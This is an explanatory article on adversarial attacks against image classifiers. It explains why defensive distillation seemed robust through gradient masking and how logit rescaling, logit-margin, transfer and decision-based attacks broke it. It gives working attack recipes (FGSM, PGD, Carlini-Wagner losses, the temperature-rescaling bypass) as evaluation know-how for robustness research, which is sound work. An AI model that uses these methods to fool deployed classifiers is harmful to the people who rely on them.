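# Gradient masking in distillation-based adversarial defences, and how to evaluate defences that must be retrained from scratch

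## What are adversarial examples, distillation and gradient masking?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. Since 2015, researchers have tried to use distillation as a defence by training a classifier to copy another model, in the hope that the copy will resist attack. Some copies do resist, but others only appear to because of gradient masking. Standard attacks follow the model's gradients (the slopes that show how the output changes as the input changes), and in a model with gradient masking, the gradients no longer help the attacker find adversarial examples. Gradient masking is hard to distinguish from real resistance even when the defended model is available. It is harder when no trained weights have been published, because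 anyone who wants to check the defence must first retrain it from scratch.

### Small changes and how to measure them

Given an input x with correct class y, a distance measure D and a limit ε, an adversarial example is an input x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε that the classifier assigns to a class other than y. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the assumption behind the limit, which is that a change this small should not alter the true class, so a changed prediction is an error. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if it must produce a particular one.

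Most of the literature uses one of three distances, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ limit of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε.

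Much of the research uses two small datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual L∞ limit is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. The MNIST limit can be so much larger because each pixel is close to either ink or blank paper, and a person can still read the digit after a substantial change in grey level. A limit is only meaningful if the distance measure is stated. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of the same name that uses 8/255 for L∞ on CIFAR-10 but 0.5 for L2.

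Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why a change of 3% per pixel can matter. In such a model, the score for a class is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights have average size m, an attacker can raise the score by εmn by increasing each pixel value by ε where its weight is positive and decreasing it by ε where its weight is negative. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.1 the score rises by more than 9, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argue that the common designs are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

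Evaluators want to know the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing this share exactly is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues note that for these distance limits it is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. In practice, evaluators run attacks and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly, called the robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound on the true share, and further attacks can lower it but not raise it. A weak attack on a fragile model can give the same figure as a strong attack on a robust one.

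### How an attack climbs the gradient

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% at T = 4. The higher temperature makes the distribution much flatter but keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change.

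Training usually measures how wrong the model is with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.14 when p_y is 87% and 4.6 when it is 1%. With the images fixed, training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack uses the same calculation to find the gradient with respect to the image, then changes the image to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed.

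The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Every pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever the gradient indicates will raise the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, although networks of that kind normally misclassify only about 1%.

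FGSM relies on the slope at x holding good over the whole distance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which clips any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and an evaluator can repeat it from several starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, counting brightness from 0 to 255, they used 7 steps of 2 within a limit of 8, and 20 steps for their hardest test. The choice of attack can greatly change the measured accuracy, which for one defended CIFAR-10 network was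 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

### White-box attacks, black-box attacks and adversarial training

All of this assumes a white-box attack, which uses the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack can use only the model's outputs or a different model. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, as cryptographers have long assumed about ciphers.

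Black-box attacks are possible largely because adversarial examples transfer. An image altered to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. An attacker can therefore train a surrogate model, use its gradients to make adversarial examples, and try them on the real target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a digit classifier that the company MetaMind hosted online, using only the labels it returned. They sent it a small set of images and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then shifted the images slightly in directions that changed the surrogate's output, sent the new images to the classifier, and retrained the surrogate. The hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they then made using the surrogate.

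The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as choosing the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of the maximum loss an attacker can cause within ε. The PGD attack approximates that maximum during training. The CIFAR-10 network with 45.8% robust accuracy was trained this way; it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Results have improved a good deal since, but adversarially robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images than undefended ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the 98 models on RobustBench's L∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes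 two versions of PGD and one black-box attack. On average, the 98 models score 12 percentage points lower on unaltered images than the best undefended model, and 7.6 points lower than undefended models with the same or a similar architecture.

### Distillation

Distillation began as a way of making models smaller. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces it to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the form now in general use, in which a large model, the teacher, produces class probabilities for each training image, and a second model, the student, learns to reproduce them.

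The student benefits because the teacher's probabilities contain information about the data that ordinary training labels leave out. An ordinary label is hard, meaning it gives only one class, such as class 3. A soft label from a teacher might give 70% class 3, 20% class 5 and 10% class 1, as in an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). From this the student can learn that class 5 is easier to confuse with class 3 than class 1 is.

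A good teacher is often too sure of itself for this to work unaided. Hinton and colleagues describe an image of a 2 to which the teacher gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. The 3 is a thousand times likelier than the 7, and that is useful information, but both numbers are so near zero that they hardly affect the loss. Raising the temperature brings them into view. At T = 20 the 3 gets about half the probability of the 2, and the 7 a little over a third. The student trains at the same high temperature, often on a weighted sum of two terms:

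loss = (1 − λ) · CE(y, p_student) + λ · T² · KL(p_teacher at T ‖ p_student at T)

CE is the cross-entropy with the hard label, at temperature 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when the two agree. The weight λ sets the balance between the terms, and the factor T² offsets the shrinking of soft-label gradients in proportion to 1/T². After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

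Distillation works as its inventors intended. In their MNIST experiments, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20.

That loss, however, only trains the student to agree with the teacher on the training images. It does not constrain the student's outputs on adversarial examples a distance ε away from them. There must be some other reason to expect a distilled student to be robust, such as a teacher that is already robust. Defensive distillation, the 2015 defence, had no robust teacher. It trained a student of the same size as the teacher at high temperature, in the hope that soft labels would make the student's outputs vary more smoothly with its input.

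### Gradient masking

Papernot, Jha and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One of their examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest stored example and so has no gradient for an attacker to follow. To explain the flaw in such defences, Goodfellow and Papernot's *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* describes a hypothetical image classifier that reports 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture shifts those figures slightly, so an attacker can see which changes make "cat" more likely. If the classifier reports only the word "airplane", a tiny change leaves the output the same and the attacker learns nothing from it. But the classifier still labels the same pictures as cats as it did before. An attacker can find such pictures by training a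 surrogate model with a smooth output, then use them against the original classifier.

So an attack can fail for two quite different reasons. Around a robust model's input there is no adversarial example within the limit. Around a masked model's input there is one, and the gradient does not reveal it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, put this in terms of loss. Let x_att be the point that the attack returns, and let the maximum run over all points within ε of x:

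- Robust: L(x_att) ≈ max L(x′) ≈ 0
- Masked: L(x_att) ≪ max L(x′)

An evaluator who runs one attack learns only L(x_att), which can be low in both cases. The maximum of L, which determines whether the model is robust, remains unknown.

The same paper has a clear case of the second kind. The model was an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. When Tramèr and colleagues computed a one-step attack from the model's own gradients, the model misclassified 26.6% of the test images. When they computed the attack on a different, undefended network and transferred the results, the model misclassified 36.3%. So for at least 9.7% of the images, the white-box attack missed a misclassified point that lay within the perturbation limit. The model's gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary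 Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished, but the loss curved so sharply close to each image that the slope there was a poor guide to the loss further out. By contrast, the white-box attack was the stronger one against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, as one would expect where gradients are informative. That network's accuracy was 50.0% under a 7-step white-box attack and 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy.

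The Inception network had learned to mask its gradients during training. In other defences the design itself makes masking unavoidable, and for these Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the narrower term obfuscated gradients. They name three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability.
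- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, so that a single run gives a poor estimate of the true slope.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, often loops, and are unusable by the time they reach the input.

Rounding is a common source of the first type. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of a heavily quantised network, which stores its numbers at low precision to save memory. The derivative of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack has no gradient to follow. Numerical instability can have the same effect in a network without a rounding step. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data, which were often so confident that their two output probabilities were computed as exactly 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect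 to each logit is the model's probability for that class minus the hard label's value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of roughly 100 between two logits is enough to round the smaller probability to zero. If the model is also right, all of these differences are exactly zero, so the gradient at the pixels is zero too, even when an adversarial example is nearby.

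## Why did defensive distillation look robust, and what broke it?

Defensive distillation unintentionally produces classifiers so confident that their gradients round to zero, the same numerical failure as in the voting-data classifiers. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method to make a network's output change smoothly with its input, and its tests seemed to show that this had worked. Within a year, other researchers found adversarial examples for almost every image they tried.

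### The recipe and the argument for it

The defence works on any neural network that ends in a softmax. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run this teacher on the training images at the same temperature, and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network, with the same architecture, on the same images and the soft labels, again at temperature T.
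4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Defensive distillation requires only one extra training run. The finished network is as fast as the original, and the defender doesn't have to generate adversarial examples, which is the slow part of adversarial training.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to stop the network from fitting its training images too tightly. They also argued that a high temperature makes a network less sensitive to its input. That argument uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes that gives the change in each output probability per unit change in each pixel. Write Fᵢ for the softmax probability of class i at temperature T. The logits z depend on the pixels x, and differentiating with the quotient rule gives

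∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

The softmax divides the logits by the temperature T inside the exponential, so differentiating it produces a factor of 1/T. Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature shrinks every entry of the Jacobian.

This does not follow even for fixed logits, because the probabilities on the right-hand side also depend on T. If two classes have logits that differ by 20, the product F₁F₂ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at T = 1 and about 0.2 at T = 20. Even after division by 20, the slope at T = 20 is nearly five million times larger than at T = 1. Raising the temperature makes a very confident network more sensitive, though it does reduce the sensitivity of an undecided one.

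The argument must also hold at step 4, where the temperature returns to 1 and the factor 1/T disappears. Papernot and colleagues suggested that training at high temperature would leave the lower sensitivity "encoded in the weights". They presented this as an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

### The results that made it famous

Papernot and colleagues tested two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and several of the same colleagues had published earlier. JSMA is a targeted L0 attack that changes a few pixel values by a large amount. In each round, it uses the Jacobian to find the values that most raise the network's output for the target class and lower its outputs for the others, then changes them. The attack fails if it has not reached the target class after altering 112 values, which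 is 14% of an MNIST image. For each network, they tried to make the network misclassify each of 100 test images as each of the nine wrong classes, so every success rate below is a share of 900 attempts.

| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
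| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100, the attack succeeded 4 times in 900 on MNIST. Across all temperatures, accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.28% on MNIST and at most 1.37% on CIFAR-10. The number of values the attack had to change, averaged over the test set, rose by 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They described this as a reduction by a factor of 10³⁰ and took it as evidence of a smoother model.

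In hindsight, the size of that factor was a warning sign. Their software used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent nonzero values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so most of these gradients were zero or close to the smallest number it could store. A working classifier also cannot be that flat everywhere. Along a straight line from a picture of a cat to a picture of a truck, the probability of "cat" has to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. If it is flat at both ends, it must fall steeply somewhere in between. The probability can therefore change sharply a short distance from a test image even when the gradient at that image is tiny.

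A second measurement in the paper supports the same conclusion. Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over the CIFAR-10 test set, counting it as zero wherever the network was wrong. The average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20, which they considered a benefit. But the network trained at T = 20 classified only 81.39% of the images correctly, so its confidence on those images must have averaged about 99.6%.

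The paper warned that other attacks might succeed and named FGSM as one to test, but said it was "not clear" how attackers who knew of the defence could exploit that knowledge. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tested FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images against the ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against the one distilled at T = 100. Defensive distillation now seemed to stop an attack that changes every pixel slightly as well as one that changes a few pixels a lot.

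### Why the gradients were zero

The Jacobian argument depends on the logits being fixed, but training determines them. During steps 1 and 3, the loss depends on the logits only through z/T. Suppose a network trained at T = 1 learns logits u. A network trained at temperature T can get the same probabilities, and so the same loss, by learning logits z = Tu. Substituting z = Tu into the Jacobian multiplies each slope ∂z/∂x by T, which cancels the factor 1/T. Such a network is therefore exactly as sensitive at its training temperature as an ordinary one.

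Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, checked this on MNIST by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The average total was 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482 for a network distilled at T = 100, which is 83 times larger.

When the temperature goes back to 1, the softmax no longer scales down these huge logits, so it saturates, giving one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. For example, if the correct class has a logit of 1,000 and the only other class has a logit of 0, the correct class gets a probability of almost exactly 1.

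- **At temperature 1**, the wrong class has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Even 64-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computer stores the probabilities as 1 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the logits is the probabilities minus the hard label, (1 − 1, 0 − 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation multiplies these zeros by the slopes of the logits, so the gradient at every pixel is zero as well. FGSM moves each pixel by ε times the sign of zero, which is no move at all.
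- **With the logits divided by 100**, the gap is 10 and the wrong class has probability 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The gradient at the scaled logits is (−4.5 × 10⁻⁵, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵). These are small numbers, but 32-bit arithmetic stores them without difficulty, and FGSM needs only their sign.

A gap of 1,000 is larger than usual, since the gap between two logits cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values, which averaged 482. But a gap of roughly 100 is enough to produce the zeros in 32-bit arithmetic.

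Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distilled networks at T = 50 on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). On MNIST and notMNIST, the gradients vanished, and the "adversarial examples" that FGSM returned for the distilled networks were usually identical to the original images, so there was usually no perturbation to resist. The gradients vanished less on SVHN, where examples made on distilled networks did fool other models.

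### Changing the temperature moves no boundary

A short proof shows that the saturation itself protects nothing. Take any trained network, any input x and any temperature T > 0. If zᵢ(x) > zⱼ(x), then zᵢ(x)/T > zⱼ(x)/T, because dividing by a positive number preserves order. The exponential function is increasing, so exp(zᵢ/T) > exp(zⱼ/T). The softmax divides both by the same positive sum, which gives Fᵢ > Fⱼ. So the class with the largest logit always has the largest probability, whatever the temperature:

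argmaxᵢ softmax(z(x)/T)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ zᵢ(x), for every x and every T > 0

Changing the temperature doesn't change the network's prediction on any input, so an image x′ is an adversarial example at temperature 1 exactly when it is one at temperature 100. Step 4 of the recipe therefore leaves the true robust accuracy unchanged but removes the gradients that an attack would use to measure it.

An attacker can therefore undo step 4 by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax. The resulting network has usable gradients and the same adversarial examples as the original, so any example found on it also works on the original.

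The proof compares one set of weights at two temperatures, so it does not show whether training at a high temperature produces different weights, with decision boundaries further from the images. Testing that requires measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial examples with an attack that the saturation does not affect.

### Carlini and Wagner's first attack

Carlini and Wagner began by repairing JSMA, the attack that defensive distillation had stopped most convincingly. JSMA has two versions, which fail for different reasons. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that their own attacks on distilled networks had computed the Jacobian from the softmax output, a version that fails because the softmax saturates.

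The original version computes the Jacobian from the logits, so saturation cannot affect it, but it also fails. For each pair of pixels, it calculates α, the effect on the target class's logit, and β, the total effect on all the other logits. It changes the pair only if α is positive and β is negative. This rule weights all logits equally, even though raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability near zero, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. If a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 but also raise the least likely class's by 15, the attack will not change that pixel, even though doing so would help. Carlini and Wagner argue that larger logits magnify this weakness.

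But larger logits cannot be the whole explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies α and β by 100, which changes neither their signs nor the ranking of the pixels, so the attack would make the same choices. Distillation must also change the logits relative to one another, perhaps by letting the logits of very unlikely classes vary more.

The repaired attack takes its gradients from softmax(z/T), which scales the large logits back down. It also ranks pixels by α − β instead of their product, and considers them one at a time instead of in pairs. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, it reached the chosen class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded in 86% and needed to change 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled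 networks. Still, it gives no sign that distillation helped.

Carlini and Wagner tested their own re-implementation of the defence, not the network that Papernot and colleagues had trained. They used TensorFlow instead of Theano and a slightly smaller learning rate. Their distilled network classified 99.1% of unaltered digits correctly, close to the 99.05% that Papernot and colleagues reported at T = 20. In their next paper, they found that JSMA's success fell rapidly as the training temperature rose, so their copies reproduced the apparent robustness as well as the accuracy. A faulty copy is therefore an unlikely explanation for the break.

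### The logit-margin attacks

Carlini and Wagner's second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the repaired JSMA with three new attacks, one for each of the usual distances. They all look for the smallest change δ that makes the network choose a target class t. The L2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the logit-margin loss

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

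The inner maximum is the highest logit among the classes other than t. While it exceeds the target's logit, f is positive and the attack keeps trying to reduce f. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the two logits are equal. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by κ, which gives a more confident misclassification. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and causing the misclassification, and the attack finds a good value by binary search.

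Because f uses the logits directly, its gradient does not vanish when the softmax saturates. Logits that are 100 times larger only make f 100 times larger, and the search over c can correct for that.

The choice of loss matters even without a defence. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary MNIST network with randomly chosen targets, computing the same margin loss from either probabilities or logits. The attack found an adversarial example in 44% of cases with probabilities and 100% with logits. The probabilities are already nearly flat around a correctly classified image, and defensive distillation makes them extremely flat.

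The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time holding the pixel that contributes least at its original value, until the L2 attack fails. The L∞ attack penalises only changes above a threshold, and lowers the threshold after each success. All three attacks found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on both distilled and undistilled networks. The table gives the average distance to an adversarial example for a randomly chosen target class.

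| Distance | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation still had a small effect, as attacks on the distilled networks needed L2 changes that were 25% larger on MNIST and 82% larger on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the L∞ results approximately equal, which is fair for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10, where the distance rose by 77%. Even so, the average L∞ change on each distilled network is below the usual limit for its dataset, 0.3 for MNIST and about 0.03 for CIFAR-10. With JSMA, an attacker appeared to need to change nearly nine times as many values on MNIST after distillation, but the better L0 attack needed 19 pixels instead of 16.

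It is unclear whether the high temperature causes the remaining difference. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation between temperature and average L2 distance (−0.05). The difference might come from the second round of training or from chance variation between networks.

Like any attack result, these distances are only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no adversarial example exists within some smaller distance. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that, for an ordinary MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, its fast method could certify an average L∞ distance of 0.031, while the best attack found examples at 0.129. Bounds that far apart would not show a difference as small as the one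 distillation made on MNIST.

### One-step attacks

Dividing the logits by T should restore FGSM's gradients, as it does for other attacks, but Carlini and Wagner write that FGSM still fails after the division and that they cannot explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's FGSM report for this result, but the experiment described there does not include the division. One possibility, which neither paper tests, is that the loss curves sharply close to each image, as it did in the Inception network that Tramèr and colleagues tested. A single long step would then miss adversarial examples that an attack with many small steps could find.

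The targeted gradient sign method, a simple change to FGSM, works against defensive distillation without any rescaling. It lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used it, the gradients of their distilled networks no longer vanished, and those networks were as vulnerable as the other networks.

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, explain the difference with the same formula as before, in which the gradient at each logit is the probability minus the label. An untargeted attack uses the correct class as the label. A saturated network already gives that class a probability of 1, so the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. A targeted attack uses the target as the label. The network gives the target a probability of 0, so the difference there is 0 − 1 = −1,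 and for the correct class it is 1 − 0 = 1. The gradient at the pixels is then

∇ₓL = ∇ₓz_correct − ∇ₓz_target

This is also the gradient of the logit margin between the two classes. On a saturated network, the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a wrong label points in the same direction as the gradient of Carlini and Wagner's custom loss.

This seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner, who also aimed FGSM at a chosen class and found that it failed because the gradients were zero. The order of calculation may explain the difference. A program that computes the target's probability first gets 0, and taking the logarithm of 0 leaves no usable gradient. A program that computes the log-probability directly from the logits gets the values of 1 and −1 above, so the same attack could work in one piece of software and fail in another.

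Defensive distillation can make an untargeted attack fail without removing the adversarial images, as Katzir and Elovici's main experiment shows. They reduced MNIST to two digits and distilled a network at T = 30. With only two classes, any image that leaves the correct class enters the other one, so targeted and untargeted attacks search for the same images. The targeted attack found them, but the untargeted attack failed because it had no gradient to follow. Katzir and Elovici conclude that defensive distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks, but that effectiveness is little evidence of robustness.

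They also argue that targeted attacks use the same gradients as training, so blocking these attacks would mean giving up the network's ability to learn. This assumes that removing gradients is the only way to stop an attack. An adversarially trained network keeps its gradients and resists attacks because it has fewer adversarial examples within the perturbation limit.

In another experiment, they trained a single network at high temperature, without a teacher or soft labels, and then set the temperature to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as one trained with full defensive distillation. The change of temperature was therefore enough to produce the apparent robustness, and distillation contributed little or nothing.

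### Attacks that do not use the network's gradients

All the attacks described so far restore the distilled network's gradients in some way and then use them. Other attacks don't use those gradients, and they also break defensive distillation.

Several of the defence's inventors ran one of these tests in the paper that introduced the term gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. At all three, FGSM failed when computed on the distilled network but succeeded when computed on an undistilled surrogate. They suggested that distillation flattens the network only very close to its training points and doesn't remove the adversarial examples further out.

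Carlini and Wagner also ran a transfer test, using the logit-margin attack and varying its confidence setting κ. Between two undefended MNIST networks, nearly all adversarial examples transferred once κ reached about 20. From an undefended network to a distilled one, the transfer rate reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. Transfer to the distilled network thus required examples that the undefended network misclassified more strongly, which fits the slightly larger distances in the table above. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's transfer tests, however, distilled networks did no better than undefended ones and often did worse.

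Transfer attacks rely on the surrogate resembling the target. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs no surrogate and uses only the model's predicted label. It starts from an image of random noise that the model assigns to a wrong class. At each step, it moves this image slightly in a random direction, keeping the same distance from the original image, and then slightly towards the original. It keeps the move only if the model still gives a wrong label. Over many steps, the noisy image moves along the boundary of the correct class and gets closer to the original.

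The Boundary Attack uses only the model's predicted labels, which don't change with temperature, so saturation cannot affect it. However, it needs many more predictions than Carlini and Wagner's attack. On a large ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million predictions per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient calculations.

Brendel and colleagues applied it to distilled networks trained with Carlini and Wagner's code. They report the median squared L2 change, divided by the number of pixel values:

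| Dataset | Undistilled | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0036 | 0.0042 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |

FGSM failed on both distilled networks. When these figures are converted to distances by taking square roots, distillation made the Boundary Attack's changes about 8% larger on MNIST and 52% larger on CIFAR-10. For the logit-margin attack, the increases were 25% and 82%. The two attacks have almost nothing in common, yet both sets of results show that distillation gave these networks a modest benefit, larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Both groups used the same training code, so the agreement is less informative about other implementations.

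### The revised version

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that the original defence masked its gradients and that attackers could evade it by transfer or with an optimisation attack such as Carlini and Wagner's. Their revision keeps the two rounds of training but sets the temperature to 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the saturation.

The new soft labels describe how uncertain the first network is. Papernot and McDaniel run each training image through it 20 times with dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of neurons on each pass. If the logits vary a great deal from one pass to the next, the network is unsure of the image. They write σ(x) for this variation and σ_max for its largest value in the training data. The second network has an additional "outlier" class, and its labels are

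- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x)/σ_max
- outlier class: α · σ(x)/σ_max
- every other class: 0

They set α to 0.9. An image keeps its hard label if the first network's predictions for it never vary, while the image with the most uncertain predictions gets a label with 90% of its weight on the outlier class. They hope the second network will learn to put unfamiliar inputs, including adversarial examples, into that class. An extra loss term on the logits is meant to handle very small perturbations.

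Papernot and McDaniel tested this on MNIST only. The revised network classified 97.28% of unaltered digits correctly, against 98.41% for the same architecture without the defence, and labelled fewer than 1% of them as outliers. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the altered image a wrong digit, because an "outlier" label means the network detected the attack. Without the defence, FGSM succeeded on 90.8% of images, JSMA on 92.2% and the optimisation attack on 96.0%. With the defence, the network correctly classified or detected a large fraction of the FGSM and JSMA examples with L2 changes of up to 4. Changes above 5 began to alter which digit a person would see.

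The masking seems to have disappeared, or at least become much weaker. Attacks computed on defended and undefended surrogates succeeded about as often as attacks computed on the network itself. Against the original defence, surrogate attacks had been far stronger than direct ones.

The robustness results are harder to interpret. FGSM only pushes an image away from its correct class, so the image can end up in the outlier class, where it counts as detected. The optimisation attack is the more demanding test because it aims at a particular digit, and it still produced examples that evaded the defence when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel describe their evaluation as preliminary.

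## When does a student inherit real robustness from its teacher?

Papernot and McDaniel's revised defence still distilled an ordinary network, so its student had no robust teacher to learn from. Most later methods start with a teacher that is already robust, usually through adversarial training, and aim to transfer that robustness to the student. Researchers have tried four designs: soft labels from an ordinary teacher, soft labels from a robust teacher, matching the teacher's input gradients or internal features, and distillation on adversarial examples.

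### Soft labels from an ordinary teacher

The simplest loss, with both networks at temperature T, is

loss = T² · KL(p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x))

On CIFAR-10, the distillation loss compares the student's ten class probabilities with the teacher's at each training image x, so a student can bring the loss to zero and still predict a different class a tiny distance from x. Even a student that copied an ordinary teacher everywhere would be no more robust than the teacher, because it would have the same adversarial examples.

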